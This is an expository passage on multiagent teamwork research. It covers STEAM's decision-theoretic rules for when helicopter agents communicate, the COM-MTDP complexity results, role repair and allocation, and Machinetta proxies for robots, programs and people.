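Once the joint intention is in force, an agent can end the plan only by changing the team state, its copy of what the team mutually believes. Tambe illustrates this with a company flying home. The fourth pilot sees enemy tanks on the route and records them in its private state. This belief matches one of the conditions that make the team plan "fly flight plan" unachievable, but it is not yet in the team state. The mismatch gives the pilot a new goal of communicating, so it broadcasts "terminate-JPG fly-flight-plan evade tank elaborations 61000 41000 right".

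The first part of the message ends the joint commitment to the flight plan and gives the reason. Evasion is the company's next team plan and the others need to join in, so the pilot does not start evading alone. The part after "elaborations" gives the tank's coordinates and direction, which the pilot includes because the designer declared an information dependency for the evasion plan. A designer can attach a different dependency to each ending condition, so the message need not include coordinates when the flight plan ends because the company has arrived.

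Only the members who share a plan need to know when it is over. For example, if a subteam is hiding and observing while the rest of the company does something else, a member who finds that the subteam's task is finished tells only the subteam.

### The rule for speaking

For a company of eight helicopters, one team plan takes a request, seven confirmations and a closing message, which makes nine broadcasts if no message is lost. A mission contains many such plans. The traffic takes up computing time and radio capacity, and in hostile territory it may put the helicopters at risk. Some of it is also redundant, such as announcing a landmark that the whole company has just passed in clear weather.

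STEAM agents therefore compare the expected value of speaking with that of staying silent, counting gains and losses for the team as a whole. Suppose an agent has learned a fact that ends the plan. Let

- B be the team's reward for ending the plan properly;
- C_c be the cost of a message;
- τ be the probability that the others do not already know the fact;
- C_mt be the cost of miscoordination, when some members stop and others carry on.

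If the agent speaks, and the message arrives, the team gets B − C_c. If it stays silent, the team gets B with probability 1 − τ, because the others knew anyway, and B − C_mt with probability τ. The expected value of silence is therefore

(1 − τ) × B + τ × (B − C_mt) = B − τ × C_mt.

Speaking is better when B − C_c is greater than this. B cancels out, leaving the rule that the agent should communicate if and only if

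τ × C_mt > C_c.

For illustration, suppose τ is 0.1, so the others very probably know already, and the penalty for sending a message, C_c, is 5. If the penalty for miscoordination, C_mt, is 100, the expected loss from silence is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than 5, so the agent speaks. If C_mt is only 10, the expected loss is 1, and the agent stays silent. With these values of τ and C_c, the decision changes at C_mt = 50.

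Tambe's pilots behaved in this way. In good visibility they did not announce reaching a waypoint, since the others could see it and little would go wrong if one of them missed it. They did announce enemy tanks, although the others would probably see those too, because the consequences of missing a tank were severe. When only one member of a team is left, τ is zero and that member sends nothing.

An agent that decides not to send a message still updates its own copy of the team state and ends the plan, assuming that the others have noticed what it noticed. If they have, this is compatible with joint intentions theory, which doesn't specify how a team must reach mutual belief. But if τ is above zero, staying silent creates some risk that the team won't reach mutual belief. The rule allows silence when this risk is counted as less harmful than sending a message.

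### Skipping the request

The same reasoning applies at the start of a plan. Let γ be the probability that the members are not yet jointly committed and C_me the cost of acting without that commitment. The agents go through the request and confirmations only if

γ × C_me > C_c.

An agent estimates γ from how it chose the new plan and who took part in the previous one. If it picked the new plan at random from several equally good ones, its teammates may have picked differently, so γ is high. If only one plan was possible, the estimate depends on who took part in the previous plan. When the whole company ends that plan together, everyone is probably ready for the next one, so γ is low. When a subteam finishes its own task and the next plan belongs to the whole company, γ is high because the rest of the company did not take part in the subteam's task.

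Two agents can estimate γ differently. An agent that wrongly thinks γ is low starts to act, then stops when it receives messages setting up the commitment and goes through the exchange with the others. An agent that wrongly thinks γ is high waits for a request that nobody will send. It discovers the mistake when it receives a message that doesn't fit the plan it is waiting for, and then searches ahead through the plans to catch up with its teammates.

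To estimate τ, STEAM assumes that all members have the same senses, so that anything one pilot can see is also visible to teammates in the same place. The designer has to supply knowledge about other sources of information, such as radio channels. Assuming identical senses is convenient for a company of identical helicopters flying together, but it would work poorly for a mixed team in which one member has a radar and another has only a map.

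### Facts that may or may not end the plan

So far the agent has known that the plan is over. A tank in the distance may turn out to be no threat, and an agent that calls off the flight for nothing causes a nuisance. Let δ be the probability that the event really does end the plan, and C_n the cost of a false alarm. Silence now does harm only if the event is real and the others have missed it. Speaking costs the message plus, with probability 1 − δ, the nuisance. The agent should therefore announce the end of the plan if and only if

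δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n.

When δ is 1, this is the earlier rule again.

If false alarms have a high nuisance cost, the rule can keep an agent silent about something rather dangerous. Tambe therefore added a weaker kind of message, which reports a threat to the plan without ending it. This message has no nuisance cost, but its benefit to the team is smaller by a small amount, C_ε. In another invented case, δ is 0.2, τ is 0.9, C_mt is 100, C_c is 5, C_n is 40 and C_ε is 8. The expected loss from silence is 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18. Announcing the end of the plan would cost 5 + 0.8 × 40 = 37, which is more than silence. Reporting a threat costs at most 5 + 8 = 13, so the agent does that.

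A pilot that can no longer do its job sends this kind of message because its failure may or may not stop the team. When any one member's contribution is enough, STEAM makes δ inversely proportional to team size. If the event matches one of the designer's ending conditions, δ is 1.

STEAM's agents applied rules to the values low, medium and high instead of performing this arithmetic. Under one rule, the expected loss from silence is medium if C_mt is high and τ is low. Under another, the agent should speak if this loss is medium and the penalty for sending a message is low. The formulas justify the form of the rules, but an agent with only three levels cannot distinguish a one-in-ten chance that its teammates have missed something from a one-in-a-hundred chance.

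### Balanced, cautious and reckless teams

Tambe tested the rules for selective communication by comparing three kinds of team with the same cost estimates. The *balanced* team followed the rules. The *cautious* team always communicated. The *reckless* team communicated only when the cost of miscoordination was high.

In one experiment, companies of four pilots flew the Attack mission under six conditions. The first was the normal case, and in the second all the pilots could hear radio messages that had previously gone only to the commander. The third also raised the communication cost from low to medium, and the fourth also made it less important for the pilots to attack at the same time. These changes gave the pilots less reason to send messages, and the balanced team sent fewer. The other two conditions added uncertainty. In poor visibility, the balanced team began to announce its waypoints.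 When the company could also choose between halting and flying on, its members exchanged requests and confirmations before doing either.

The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. It did not send fewer when the penalty for sending messages increased.

The reckless team failed even in the normal case. It got stuck on the way to the battle position because one pilot withheld a message that the others needed. They almost certainly did not know its content (τ was high), but the cost of miscoordination was only medium, so the pilot stayed silent under the reckless rule. Tambe designed the second condition partly to get the team past this point. In that condition, the team reached the battle position but withheld other messages there and left some members stranded.

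Larger teams could not run the cautious policy, because all of a team's agents shared one workstation and the simulation fell behind real time with more than six cautious pilots in Attack or seven in Transport. Tambe also compared the timing of messages with the share of each pilot's current plans that were team plans. The correlation was 0.80 for the cautious team and −0.34 for the balanced team, which fits his description of the balanced team as one that communicates little while its joint work is going smoothly.

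In the first Transport scenario, the reckless team carried out the mission properly with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team used. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports reached the meeting point late, the reckless team no longer carried out the mission properly, but the balanced team still did. He took the first result as a sign that the balanced team could be more selective about what it communicated, and the second as an illustration of the risk of communicating too little.

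These experiments show that a team can leave out most of its messages and still do its job, provided it chooses with some care which ones to send. They don't show how good the choice was, because both alternatives were extreme. A balanced team that sent twice as many messages as it needed would still have sent far fewer than the cautious one.

### A model of optimal communication

Measuring how far STEAM falls short requires a definition of the best possible team. In 2002, Pynadath and Tambe, in *Multiagent Teamwork*, proposed one, and *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* is the extended version of that work. Their model, COM-MTDP, describes a team problem by eight components:

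- the possible states of the world;
- the actions open to each agent;
- the messages each agent can send;
- the probability that a given joint action leads from one state to another;
- the observations each agent can make;
- the probability of each set of observations in each state;
- the beliefs each agent can hold;
- a reward that all the agents share.

Time is divided into rounds. In each round, every agent makes an observation, decides whether to send a message, updates its beliefs with the messages it has received, and acts. The reward is a value that depends on the state and the actions, minus a penalty for any messages. A team's performance is its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds.

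In this model, mutual belief and joint commitments have value only if they raise the expected reward. This makes the test fair, since a message that satisfies joint intentions theory may still not raise that reward.

The model also shows how the difficulty of planning for the best possible team depends on what the agents can observe and whether messages are free.

| What the agents observe | Free messages | Costly or no messages |
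|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents' combined observations reveal the state | P-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Even their combined observations leave doubt | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
| The agents observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Problems in P can be solved in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Planning for a single agent that sees the world imperfectly is PSPACE-complete. No algorithm can solve every case of a NEXP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

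Free messages help so much because they let agents tell each other everything they observe. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* proves that no other communication policy does better in this case, so the team can plan as though it were one agent with many sensors. If messages carry any penalty, each agent has to consider what the others may have seen and what they will do if it stays silent. Helicopter teams face such a penalty and see only part of the battlefield, so their planning problem is in the hardest class.

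The paper therefore examines a narrower decision, the one STEAM's rule addresses. The first agent to learn that the team has achieved its goal can announce this now or never. Let Δ be the team's expected reward if the agent speaks, minus the expected reward if it doesn't. The *locally optimal* policy is to speak whenever Δ is zero or more. To calculate Δ, the agent has to consider every past consistent with what it has seen and every future that might follow. The work grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but is still far less than searching all possible policies.

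STEAM's rule has the same structure but replaces these sums with three numbers. The product τ × C_mt stands for the expected cost of leaving the others uninformed, and C_c for the expected cost of the message. The paper calls the rule "a crude approximation" of the full criterion, but an agent can apply it in constant time.

### The escort and the transport

The paper measures the error on a small problem with two helicopters. An escort and a transport fly in a straight line to a destination, with an enemy radar at an unknown point on the way. Only the escort can destroy the radar, so the transport flies low at half speed until it knows that the radar is gone. The team earns a reward for every round that each helicopter spends at the destination. After destroying the radar, the escort has to decide whether to tell the transport, which may have seen it happen.

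The experiment varies the transport's chance of seeing this and the penalty for sending the message, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each of the resulting 121 versions of the problem, the paper calculates the expected reward under several policies. An escort that follows Jennings's policy always announces the destruction of the radar, and a silent escort never does. STEAM is tested twice, with a low and a medium estimate of C_mt. The losses below are relative to the locally optimal policy.

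| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Jennings | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low C_mt | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium C_mt | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always communicating and never communicating are about equally bad on average, and STEAM loses roughly half as much as either, or less. Jennings reported that his agents wasted less effort than silent ones. The calculation confirms this for many versions of the problem, but silence is better when messages carry a high penalty and the transport can probably see for itself.

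STEAM falls short because, for a given message penalty and a given chance of being seen, it either always sends the message or never does. The locally optimal escort also considers where the transport is. If the transport still has a long way to go, even a message with a high penalty is worth sending, since the transport will save many rounds by speeding up. If it is nearly there, the message isn't worth sending. A designer can give STEAM a different C_mt for each team plan, but within one plan the rule ignores details such as the transport's position.

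With the medium estimate of C_mt, STEAM also sends too many messages when each message carries a large penalty and the transport is unlikely to see the radar destroyed. Tambe noticed unnecessary communication in the Transport domain in 1997, probably in the scenario where the reckless team managed with one or two messages, but treated it as an exception. In the later analysis, it occurs across a range of conditions. *Conflicts in teamwork* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2005) repeats this conclusion about the group's own system. A designer who overestimates the harm of miscoordination, which is a natural way to be careful, therefore makes the team send needless messages.

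In many versions of the problem, the locally optimal escort sometimes stays silent when the transport hasn't seen the radar destroyed. The two then have no mutual belief that the radar is gone. A team that strictly followed joint intentions theory would try to establish that belief, and would earn less reward in those cases.

A search program that tried out different policies found the best one, which nobody had programmed. When the transport has a good chance of seeing that the radar has been destroyed, the escort waits one round after destroying it and watches how far the transport moves. The escort sends the message only if the transport is still slow, because a transport that has sped up already knows. This policy outperformed the locally optimal policy by only 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most, and the search always took more than 150 minutes, compared with less than 5 seconds for the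 locally optimal policy.

This test is careful but covers only a small part of STEAM, a single message between two agents about one achieved goal. It leaves out requests, confirmations and threats. It also needs exact probabilities and rewards, which the designers of a real team rarely have. The averages give equal weight to all 121 versions, but a real mission might fall mostly where STEAM does badly or mostly where it does well. The explanation for the errors applies more widely than the figures, because any rule that compares a few fixed estimates will miss whatever depends on the details of the current situation.

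Roth's thesis (2007) examines when the members of a team should communicate and what they should say. Her agents start with a centralized policy for the whole team and reason about communication only while carrying it out. This moves some of the computation from planning to execution, which makes planning more tractable.

### Machinetta's cycle

Scerri, Pynadath and colleagues introduced Machinetta in *Team Oriented Programming and Proxy Agents* (2003) because the first generation of proxies had proved limited with larger teams in harder environments. The new proxies kept the same basic scheme, using joint intentions and filtering messages.

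A proxy receives new beliefs from the team member it represents (a robot, agent or person) and from other proxies. When a belief comes from its own member, a function named "communicate?" determines whether the proxy should pass it on. Pynadath and Tambe describe ways to make this decision. The proxy also checks its beliefs against its plan templates to see whether to create a new plan, and against the ending conditions of its current plans to see whether to end them.

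Suppose a firefighter reports that the fire in building 12 is out. The firefighter's proxy adds this to its beliefs and sends it to the other proxies in the team. Each of them finds that the belief meets the plan's condition for being achieved, and ends its own copy of the plan.

The early version of this algorithm assumed that proxies are truthful and that communication is perfect. The first assumption lets a proxy accept a teammate's report without checking it, and the second lets it treat a belief as shared as soon as it has sent it, without acknowledgements or repeated messages. Proxies can therefore establish mutual belief by copying their beliefs to one another. Two proxies with the same templates and the same beliefs will create and end the same plans, and their plans can differ only where "communicate?" has prevented a belief from being sent.

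*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* makes the same two assumptions, so its results don't cover cases where either assumption fails. A lost message about building 12 would leave some proxies committed to fighting a fire that is already out. A false message, perhaps from a faulty sensor, would end the plan for the whole team while the building was still burning. STEAM's repeated requests offered some protection at the start of a plan, but its rule for ending a plan also assumed reliable communication.

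Team size is also a problem, because a proxy that sends a belief to everyone sends more copies as the team grows. Xu, Scerri and colleagues judged in *An Integrated Token-Based Algorithm for Scalable Coordination* that the coordination algorithms of their time could not handle very large teams efficiently. They instead built on methods that pass tokens from agent to agent to share information and allocate tasks.

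## How roles are filled and refilled

Requests, confirmations and announcements keep a team in agreement about which plan is running, but they do not determine how losing a member affects that plan. When a helicopter crashes, the remaining agents have to work out whether the plan can continue without it and, if not, which of them could replace it. STEAM's agents do this using role information that the designer attaches to each team plan.

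A role describes in general terms what one member or subteam does for the plan, and it limits its holder to certain operators beneath the plan. In "wait while battle position scouted", for example, the scouting role limits its holders to scouting operators. The description fits any helicopter with the right abilities, so one helicopter can take over the role from another.

### Which losses end a plan

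The designer can declare three relations:

- In an AND-combination, the team carries out the plan only if every member performs its role.
- In an OR-combination, it is enough that one member does.
- In a role dependency, one member can perform its role only if another member performs its own.

Tambe combines AND and OR in an example with three members. Let a, b and c mean that members A, B and C perform their roles. The plan requires

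(a ∨ b) ∧ c,

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A and B might be two scouts, either of which can find a landing zone, and C the only helicopter that can carry the troops. Losing C makes the plan unachievable, but losing just one of the scouts does not.

The designer can also add a dependency, for instance that B can scout only if A does (b ⇒ a). Losing A then disables B too and ends the plan, but the team can still manage without B.

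| Members lost | (a ∨ b) ∧ c | The same, with B dependent on A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Achievable | Unachievable |
| B | Achievable | Achievable |
| C | Unachievable | Unachievable |
| A and B | Unachievable | Unachievable |

Flying in formation is an OR-combination, so the company can lose a helicopter and keep flying. But every other pilot's role depends on the lead helicopter, so if the lead crashes, nobody can perform their role. Tambe calls it a *critical role failure* when the failure of a single role makes the whole plan unachievable. Every role in an AND-combination is critical, while a role in an OR-combination is critical only if all the other members depend on it.

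To use these relations, an agent has to know which teammates have failed. Helicopter pilots can see that a teammate's aircraft has been destroyed, but soccer players have to infer what a teammate is doing from its movements, such as whether it is running forward to receive a pass. Agents also learn about failures from messages, since members announce role changes and may report that they can't perform their roles. STEAM also has general rules by which agents conclude that a role isn't being performed if nobody has it, and that a subteam is incapable if all its members are.

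### Repairing a team

When the agents infer that a plan has become unachievable, they start another team plan, called "repair". Making repair a team plan commits every member to it, so anyone who finds a solution, or finds that there is none, has to tell the others. If the plan failed because of a condition specific to the domain, such as tanks on the route, the agents use a response that the programmers wrote for that domain. If it failed because of a missing role, each agent analyses the failure. For a critical role, the agents then look for a substitute:

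1. Each member compares its own capabilities, and those of other members and subteams, with the requirements of the role. Whoever caused the failure is not a candidate.
2. The member rules out any candidate whose existing commitments are already critical. This excludes participants in an AND-combination and anyone on whom all the other members depend.
3. A remaining candidate takes the role and announces this to the team. An individual can volunteer itself, and a leader can volunteer its subteam.
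4. The new holder of the role deletes any old roles and commitments that conflict with it.

The second step prevents the team from filling one critical role by vacating another.

In the helicopter company whose orders assigned no scout, STEAM's agents detect that the scouting role is unfilled. This is a critical role failure because the plan is an AND-combination, which requires both the scouting role and the waiting role. The agents find a subteam of the waiting company that can scout. The subteam's leader volunteers it for the role and tells the company, the subteam's members delete their conflicting commitments, and the company carries out the plan with the new scouts.

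Read literally, the second step should have ruled this out, because the waiting helicopters already belong to an AND-combination. Presumably the non-scouts share the waiting role as a group, so one subteam can leave as long as others remain. If the designer had given each waiting helicopter its own role in the AND-combination, they would all have been critical, and the company would have had no candidates. Whether a repair succeeds therefore depends on how finely the designer divided the roles, which is easy to get wrong because the division makes no difference until something fails.

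Some repairs involve only part of the team. If a subteam's own plan fails, the subteam goes through the same steps but sends messages only to its own members. If a member can't act because the teammate it depended on has failed, but the team plan is still achievable, that member only needs to find another teammate who can serve the same purpose.

Repair fails when no member is performing its role, or when nobody can take over a critical role. The agents then start a team plan called "complete failure", which in the Attack domain means returning to base. For example, a company that has lost its only scout returns to base if none of the survivors can scout. Because "complete failure" is a team plan, no pilot can start it without consulting the others. When the failure affects only a subteam, the subteam concludes that it can't perform its role in the larger team's plan. The larger team may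 then be able to find a substitute for the whole subteam.

This procedure handles emergencies well, but it begins only after a plan has become unachievable. In the three-member example, losing A makes B the only scout and therefore critical, but the team does nothing about this until B is lost too. None of the four steps ranks the candidates, so the team gets a member that is able and free to do the job, but not necessarily the best one available.

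### How many assignments there are

Role repair changes an existing assignment, and in STEAM and TEAMCORE the developer was largely responsible for the initial one. Nair, Tambe and Marsella (2003), in *Role Allocation and Reallocation in Multiagent Teams*, show how difficult it is to choose an initial assignment even for a small team. In their example, helicopters must carry cargo through enemy territory by one of three routes. Scouts must first clear a route, and they are safer in larger groups, but each additional scout leaves one fewer helicopter to carry cargo.

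The developer has to divide the helicopters among four groups, one scouting team for each route and one transport team. Six identical helicopters can be divided in 84 ways. If the helicopters all differed, as the members of a mixed team do, there would be 4⁶ = 4,096 ways, because each could go to any of the four groups.

The best division of roles also depends on the risks of each route. Under one set of failure probabilities, Nair and colleagues found that the best division had three transports and three scouts, with one scout on the second route and two on the third. When they swapped the probabilities for those two routes, the best division had four transports and two scouts, both on the second route. When they made the third route safer still, it had five transports and one scout, on the third route. A developer who assigns roles by hand would have to know these probabilities in advance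 and revise the assignment whenever they changed.

The initial assignment also depends on what the team will do later. If a scout fails, a transport can replace it, but only by dumping its cargo and loading scouting equipment. If replacing a scout this way loses the team little, the team can begin with fewer scouts. The team also has to decide whether to wait until all the scouts have failed or to send a replacement earlier.

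To study these choices, Nair and colleagues extend the kind of model that Pynadath and Tambe used for communication. In their version, agents alternate between rounds of taking roles and rounds of carrying them out, and taking a role has its own penalty. They prove that deciding whether a policy for taking roles can reach a given total reward is NEXP-complete, even if the designer has already fixed what agents do within each role. Even a small team has many possible policies. An agent that chooses between two roles and makes one of two observations in each round can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories over three rounds. A policy specifies a choice for each history, so the agent has 2⁷ = 128 policies. Six such agents have 2⁴² combinations, more than four trillion.

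An exhaustive search is therefore infeasible for realistic teams. Tambe and colleagues describe a method that makes the search easier by using the plan hierarchy to split the problem into parts and calculate an upper limit on the reward that any assignment in a group could earn. If this limit is lower than the reward of an assignment already found, the program discards the whole group without examining each assignment in it. The method helps a developer choose an assignment before the mission, but it is less suited to a burning city, where new roles appear during the mission and the team members who could fill them are already busy.

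### Offering roles from proxy to proxy

Machinetta's developers wanted the team to keep revising its assignments as it worked. In *Getting Robots, Agents and People to Cooperate*, Scerri, Johnson and colleagues (2003) describe the problems with their previous methods. Their earlier proxies gave each role to the first member to volunteer. That is quick, but it can send a fire engine from the far side of the city because its proxy answered first. The group then added auctions, which improve the choice but require too much computation and too many messages in a large team. If 100 members each bid for 50 roles, the proxies have to send 5,000 bids, and they may have to repeat this when the situation changes.

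Scerri and colleagues also object to the usual practice of reassigning a role only when its holder has completely failed. A team that follows this practice can't use members who have just become free, or move someone from an adequate role to one where they would be much more useful. The researchers expected reassignment to be the norm in the disaster response they had in mind.

The team-oriented program supplies a simple initial role assignment. The assignment may name a particular member or give a rule, such as choosing the nearest capable member or whoever discovered the problem. For example, a paramedic who finds an injured person gets the role of helping that person. In some domains, the initial assignment may be enough most of the time.

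After that, the holder of a role can offer it to someone else. Suppose a fire engine finds a burning building and gets the role of fighting the fire, but has little water left. Its proxy offers the role to the proxy of a second engine. That engine is busy with a larger fire, so its proxy declines, and the role passes to a third engine's proxy, which accepts. If a better-placed engine becomes free later, the role can move again, even though no engine has failed. If nobody accepts a role, Machinetta can refer it to a person.

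Offering a role to one proxy at a time takes far fewer messages than an auction if someone accepts early, though in the worst case the role may still pass through the whole team. The first member to accept may not be the best one, but the team can pass the role on later, so it doesn't have to find the best assignment at the outset.

Two members can also exchange roles. Scerri and colleagues give the example of a robot that finds an injured person it can't help. It offers the role of helping them to a human paramedic who is searching another part of the building, and may take over the search in return. The two members can arrange this between themselves, whereas in STEAM the plan would have had to fail first and the whole team or subteam would have been involved in repairing it.

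Exchanges between pairs can still leave the team with a poor overall assignment. If several people are found injured within a few minutes, several proxies may try to recruit the same paramedic. The proxies can then transfer responsibility for filling these roles to a central point, such as a command centre, which assigns the roles together and can minimise the total distance the paramedics travel. The command centre doesn't need to know every detail, because a paramedic who arrives without the right equipment can exchange patients with a colleague nearby.

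Frequent reassignment can waste time and effort, as with the transport that must dump its cargo. A fire engine that keeps leaving one fire for a slightly more suitable one may spend its time driving. The rules for passing on a role therefore have to consider the time and effort already put into it, and how much these should count depends on the domain. For very large teams, the group later developed a method in which proxies pass roles to one another as tokens, and each proxy uses a threshold to decide whether to keep a role.

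### A test bed for rescue teams

Scerri and colleagues built a test bed for these ideas around the response to an earthquake. The RoboCup Rescue simulator models the city, where software agents drive fire trucks, look for fires and try to put them out, and a person plays the fire chief. The search for trapped civilians takes place in a physical building, with a real robot and a human paramedic. The paramedic's proxy runs on a handheld computer, which the paramedic uses to communicate with the robot and the fire chief. The robot can find people and lead them to safety, and the paramedic can talk to injured people through its microphone and speaker.

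The group tested its role allocation method in this rescue domain and reported that the results supported its hypothesis that a team can perform better when it also draws on people's ability to coordinate. This finding does not show how much a team gains from passing roles on without waiting for a failure.

### Trials with uncrewed aircraft

Machinetta has also controlled real aircraft. *Transitioning Multiagent Technology to UAV Applications* (Scerri, Von Gonten and colleagues, 2008) describes a project by Carnegie Mellon University and L-3 Communications to find radio transmitters with small uncrewed aircraft (UAVs). Each aircraft measures signal strength, maps where transmitters are likely to be, and flies where its map is most uncertain. It shares its most informative readings with some of the others, and sends out its planned path so that they mostly search elsewhere. The aircraft divide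 the work through this sharing, and the paper describes no offers of roles. The team flew aircraft with a 60-inch wingspan, three of them in close formation to compare their sensors, and then tested the search for transmitters. The live flights agreed qualitatively with a detailed simulation. The measurements of how performance changes with the number of aircraft, up to 20, came from simulation. Flights in which the aircraft would go on to film the suspected transmitters were still only planned.

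The core of Machinetta needed no significant changes, but the software around it did. The engineers moved the system from Linux to Windows, converted coordinates and signal units, and added a layer that checked whether each waypoint lay within the operating area and let them override the proxies at any time. During the flights, an aircraft occasionally circled a single waypoint. Machinetta was sending updates so fast that commands to different aircraft collided and some were lost, and the autopilot circled the last waypoint when no new one arrived. Carnegie Mellon's own simulator had not shown this problem, but the detailed simulation reproduced it because it ran the proxies on a real network and used the same interface software. The fault was easy to fix, and it was harmless because the aircraft only circled. Scerri and colleagues point out that if Machinetta had issued low-level flight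 commands instead of waypoints, lost messages could have crashed an aircraft. When they wrote, the technology was not yet a commercial product. A limited literature search found no later flight tests of Machinetta.

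## How a proxy represents a robot, a program or a person

Engineers could put Machinetta on uncrewed aircraft with almost no changes to its core because the core contains nothing specific to aircraft. It handles plans, roles and messages, and other software turns the results into waypoints. TEAMCORE introduced this division in 1999 so that programs with no teamwork abilities could join teams. Machinetta later used it to let people join in the same way. People are harder to represent than programs because they have their own goals and may not know what commitments a proxy holds on their behalf.

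### Why teamwork went into a wrapper

Pynadath and colleagues describe two other ways of building a team from existing programs. One is to write coordination plans into each program, which requires developers to be able to change every program's code. For the evacuation team, they would have had to write the plans in four programming languages. The other is to leave the programs unchanged and write special wrappers for each application, but most of the coordination plans then have to be rewritten for the next application. With a general wrapper, the developers write the teamwork rules once, and the agent only has to receive requests and send answers.

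The idea had precedents. Jennings's electricity system kept teamwork fairly separate from problem solving, and the COLLAGEN system wrapped a single program so that it could collaborate with one user. TEAMCORE applied the idea to a whole team of programs from different laboratories.

TEAMCORE also had no central coordinator. Its wrappers broadcast directly to one another, whereas the Open Agent Architecture, an earlier way of connecting such programs, passed information through a central facilitator. Each agent had its own wrapper. Pynadath and colleagues considered letting one wrapper serve several agents, which would reduce the number of messages. But that wrapper would have more computing to do, and if it failed, the team would lose several members at once.

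### The wrapper has the plan, the agent sees the world

In STEAM, the same program observed the world and contained the team plan. A wrapper puts the plan in a separate program from the agent. For example, a helicopter pilot agent can detect that another helicopter has crashed, but it may not have information about which helicopters are in its team. Its wrapper stores the team's membership and the conditions for ending the plan, but can't observe anything itself. STEAM's rules for sharing beliefs apply between teammates, not between a wrapper and its own agent.

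TEAMCORE fills this gap with two kinds of automatic request. A *task request* tells the agent to start or stop an activity. For example, the wrapper may ask a pilot to fly in formation behind another helicopter. A *monitoring request* asks the agent to watch for something. The wrapper generates it as follows:

1. It looks up the conditions that would make the current team plan achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.
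2. It compares them with the list of things its agent can observe. A pilot's list includes the status of other helicopters and of ground units.
3. It asks the agent to watch for the conditions that match, such as a change in the status of a particular helicopter.
4. When the agent replies, the wrapper translates the reply into a private belief of its own. STEAM's ordinary rules then determine whether to tell the other wrappers.

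A pilot agent that knows nothing about the formation can therefore supply the observation that ends the formation's flight. The method is rather wasteful, because every wrapper requests the observation if its agent can make it. Seven pilots may all be watching the eighth, which is useful if one of them loses sight of it but otherwise takes effort they could use for something else. Pynadath and colleagues left the question of how to divide the watching better to later work.

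### Inside a Machinetta proxy

A Machinetta proxy has five components.

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Communication | Exchanges messages with other proxies |
| Coordination | Works out what the team's plans and roles require |
| State | Stores the proxy's beliefs for the other components to use |
| Adjustable autonomy | Decides whether the proxy makes a coordination decision or refers it to the team member |
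| RAP interface | Exchanges information with the robot, agent or person |

Suppose a fire engine is low on water and its proxy offers a second proxy the role of fighting the fire at building 12. The second proxy's communication component receives the message and adds the offer to the state. The coordination component finds the offer there and checks that its team member can fight fires and is free. The adjustable autonomy component then decides who should answer. If it refers the question to the team member, the RAP interface delivers it and puts the answer into the state as a new belief. If the answer is yes, the coordination component takes up the role and the communication component sends the acceptance to the first proxy.

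Each component hides details from the others. The coordination component uses the available bandwidth and the cost of a message, whether the link is wired or wireless. The adjustable autonomy component uses the cost of asking the team member and the probability of a reply, but has no information about how the interface obtains the reply. As extreme possibilities, Scerri and colleagues suggest that the interface might infer a person's answer from an emotional reaction or directly alter a robot's memory.

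A fire engine and a human fire chief can have nearly the same proxy because their different capabilities, and the different costs and probabilities of getting an answer from them, are stored as data. Only the RAP interface needs different code. For a fire engine controlled by software, the interface can send a role in whatever format the program reads. For the fire chief, it shows the fires and fire trucks on a map of the city, since people are good at seeing patterns in pictures, and leaves out details that might overwhelm the chief.

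Scerri and colleagues tried to minimize what a proxy knew about its team member and planned to test whether proxies needed to know more. Proxies might need more, because team members differ in ways that a list of capabilities does not record. A person who knows the reason for a request can use it to adapt and help the team, but a route planner has no use for it. A person is likely to have more accurate information about their own situation than a robot has about its own, but may not be able to express it in a form that a robot can use. People also get tired and miss things they would have noticed earlier in the day.

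### What membership means for a person

The sample firefighting plan in Scerri and colleagues' paper requires three to six RAPs that can fight a fire, and the same RAP must travel to the fire and put it out. The plan doesn't specify whether the RAPs are people, robots or programs, so a human firefighter qualifies if her proxy lists the right capabilities.

A person's proxy receives offers of roles, which either the person or the proxy can refuse. Once the person accepts a role, the plan lets them decide how to carry it out. The proxy keeps track of the commitment, tells the other proxies when the plan is complete, and can look for someone else to take the role if the person is overloaded. Scerri and colleagues compare the proxy to a "personal assistant". The fire chief in their experiments, who helps assign roles to up to ten fire trucks, also belongs to the team through a proxy.

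The TEAMCORE wrappers of 1999 made commitments and assigned tasks without considering that an agent might have tasks, goals and preferences of its own. Pynadath and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding other researchers' methods for balancing such demands. The omission did little harm when the agent was a route planner with nothing else to do. It would matter for a planner that was also serving another customer, and even more for a person, because the wrapper could commit her to something she had never agreed to.

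Machinetta's adjustable autonomy component partly addresses this problem by letting the proxy ask the person before it accepts a role. If the proxy decides not to ask, the person is in the same position as the 1999 agents. It is therefore important that the proxy decides well when to ask, as the group had already found with Electric Elves, an office assistant for its own researchers.

### Has the person formed a joint intention?

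Suppose the firefighter's proxy accepts the role at building 12 without asking her and displays the address. She drives there to put out the fire, so she has an individual intention. But she may not know that there is a team plan, who else has a role in it, or that the others expect to hear from her if she gives up. A joint persistent goal requires mutual belief about all the members' goals and about their duty to inform one another. The proxies meet these conditions approximately, as STEAM's agents do. The firefighter doesn't, so only the proxies hold the joint intention.

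She would come much closer if the proxy had told her about the plan and her teammates, and she had accepted the role knowing that they would rely on her. Even without this briefing, she might count as acting jointly if Blomberg is right that people can act together without mutual belief about each other's intentions. But she still would not know that she has a duty to report.

Joint commitments are meant to impose that duty. If a firefighter decides that the building is beyond saving and leaves for another fire without telling her proxy, the proxy still holds the commitment, and the other proxies still treat her role as filled. The commander who flew home alone caused the same problem, but here the communication failure is between a team member and its own proxy. A proxy can keep asking a program for reports with little overhead, but a firefighter may be too busy to answer, and constant questions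 would distract her from the fire.

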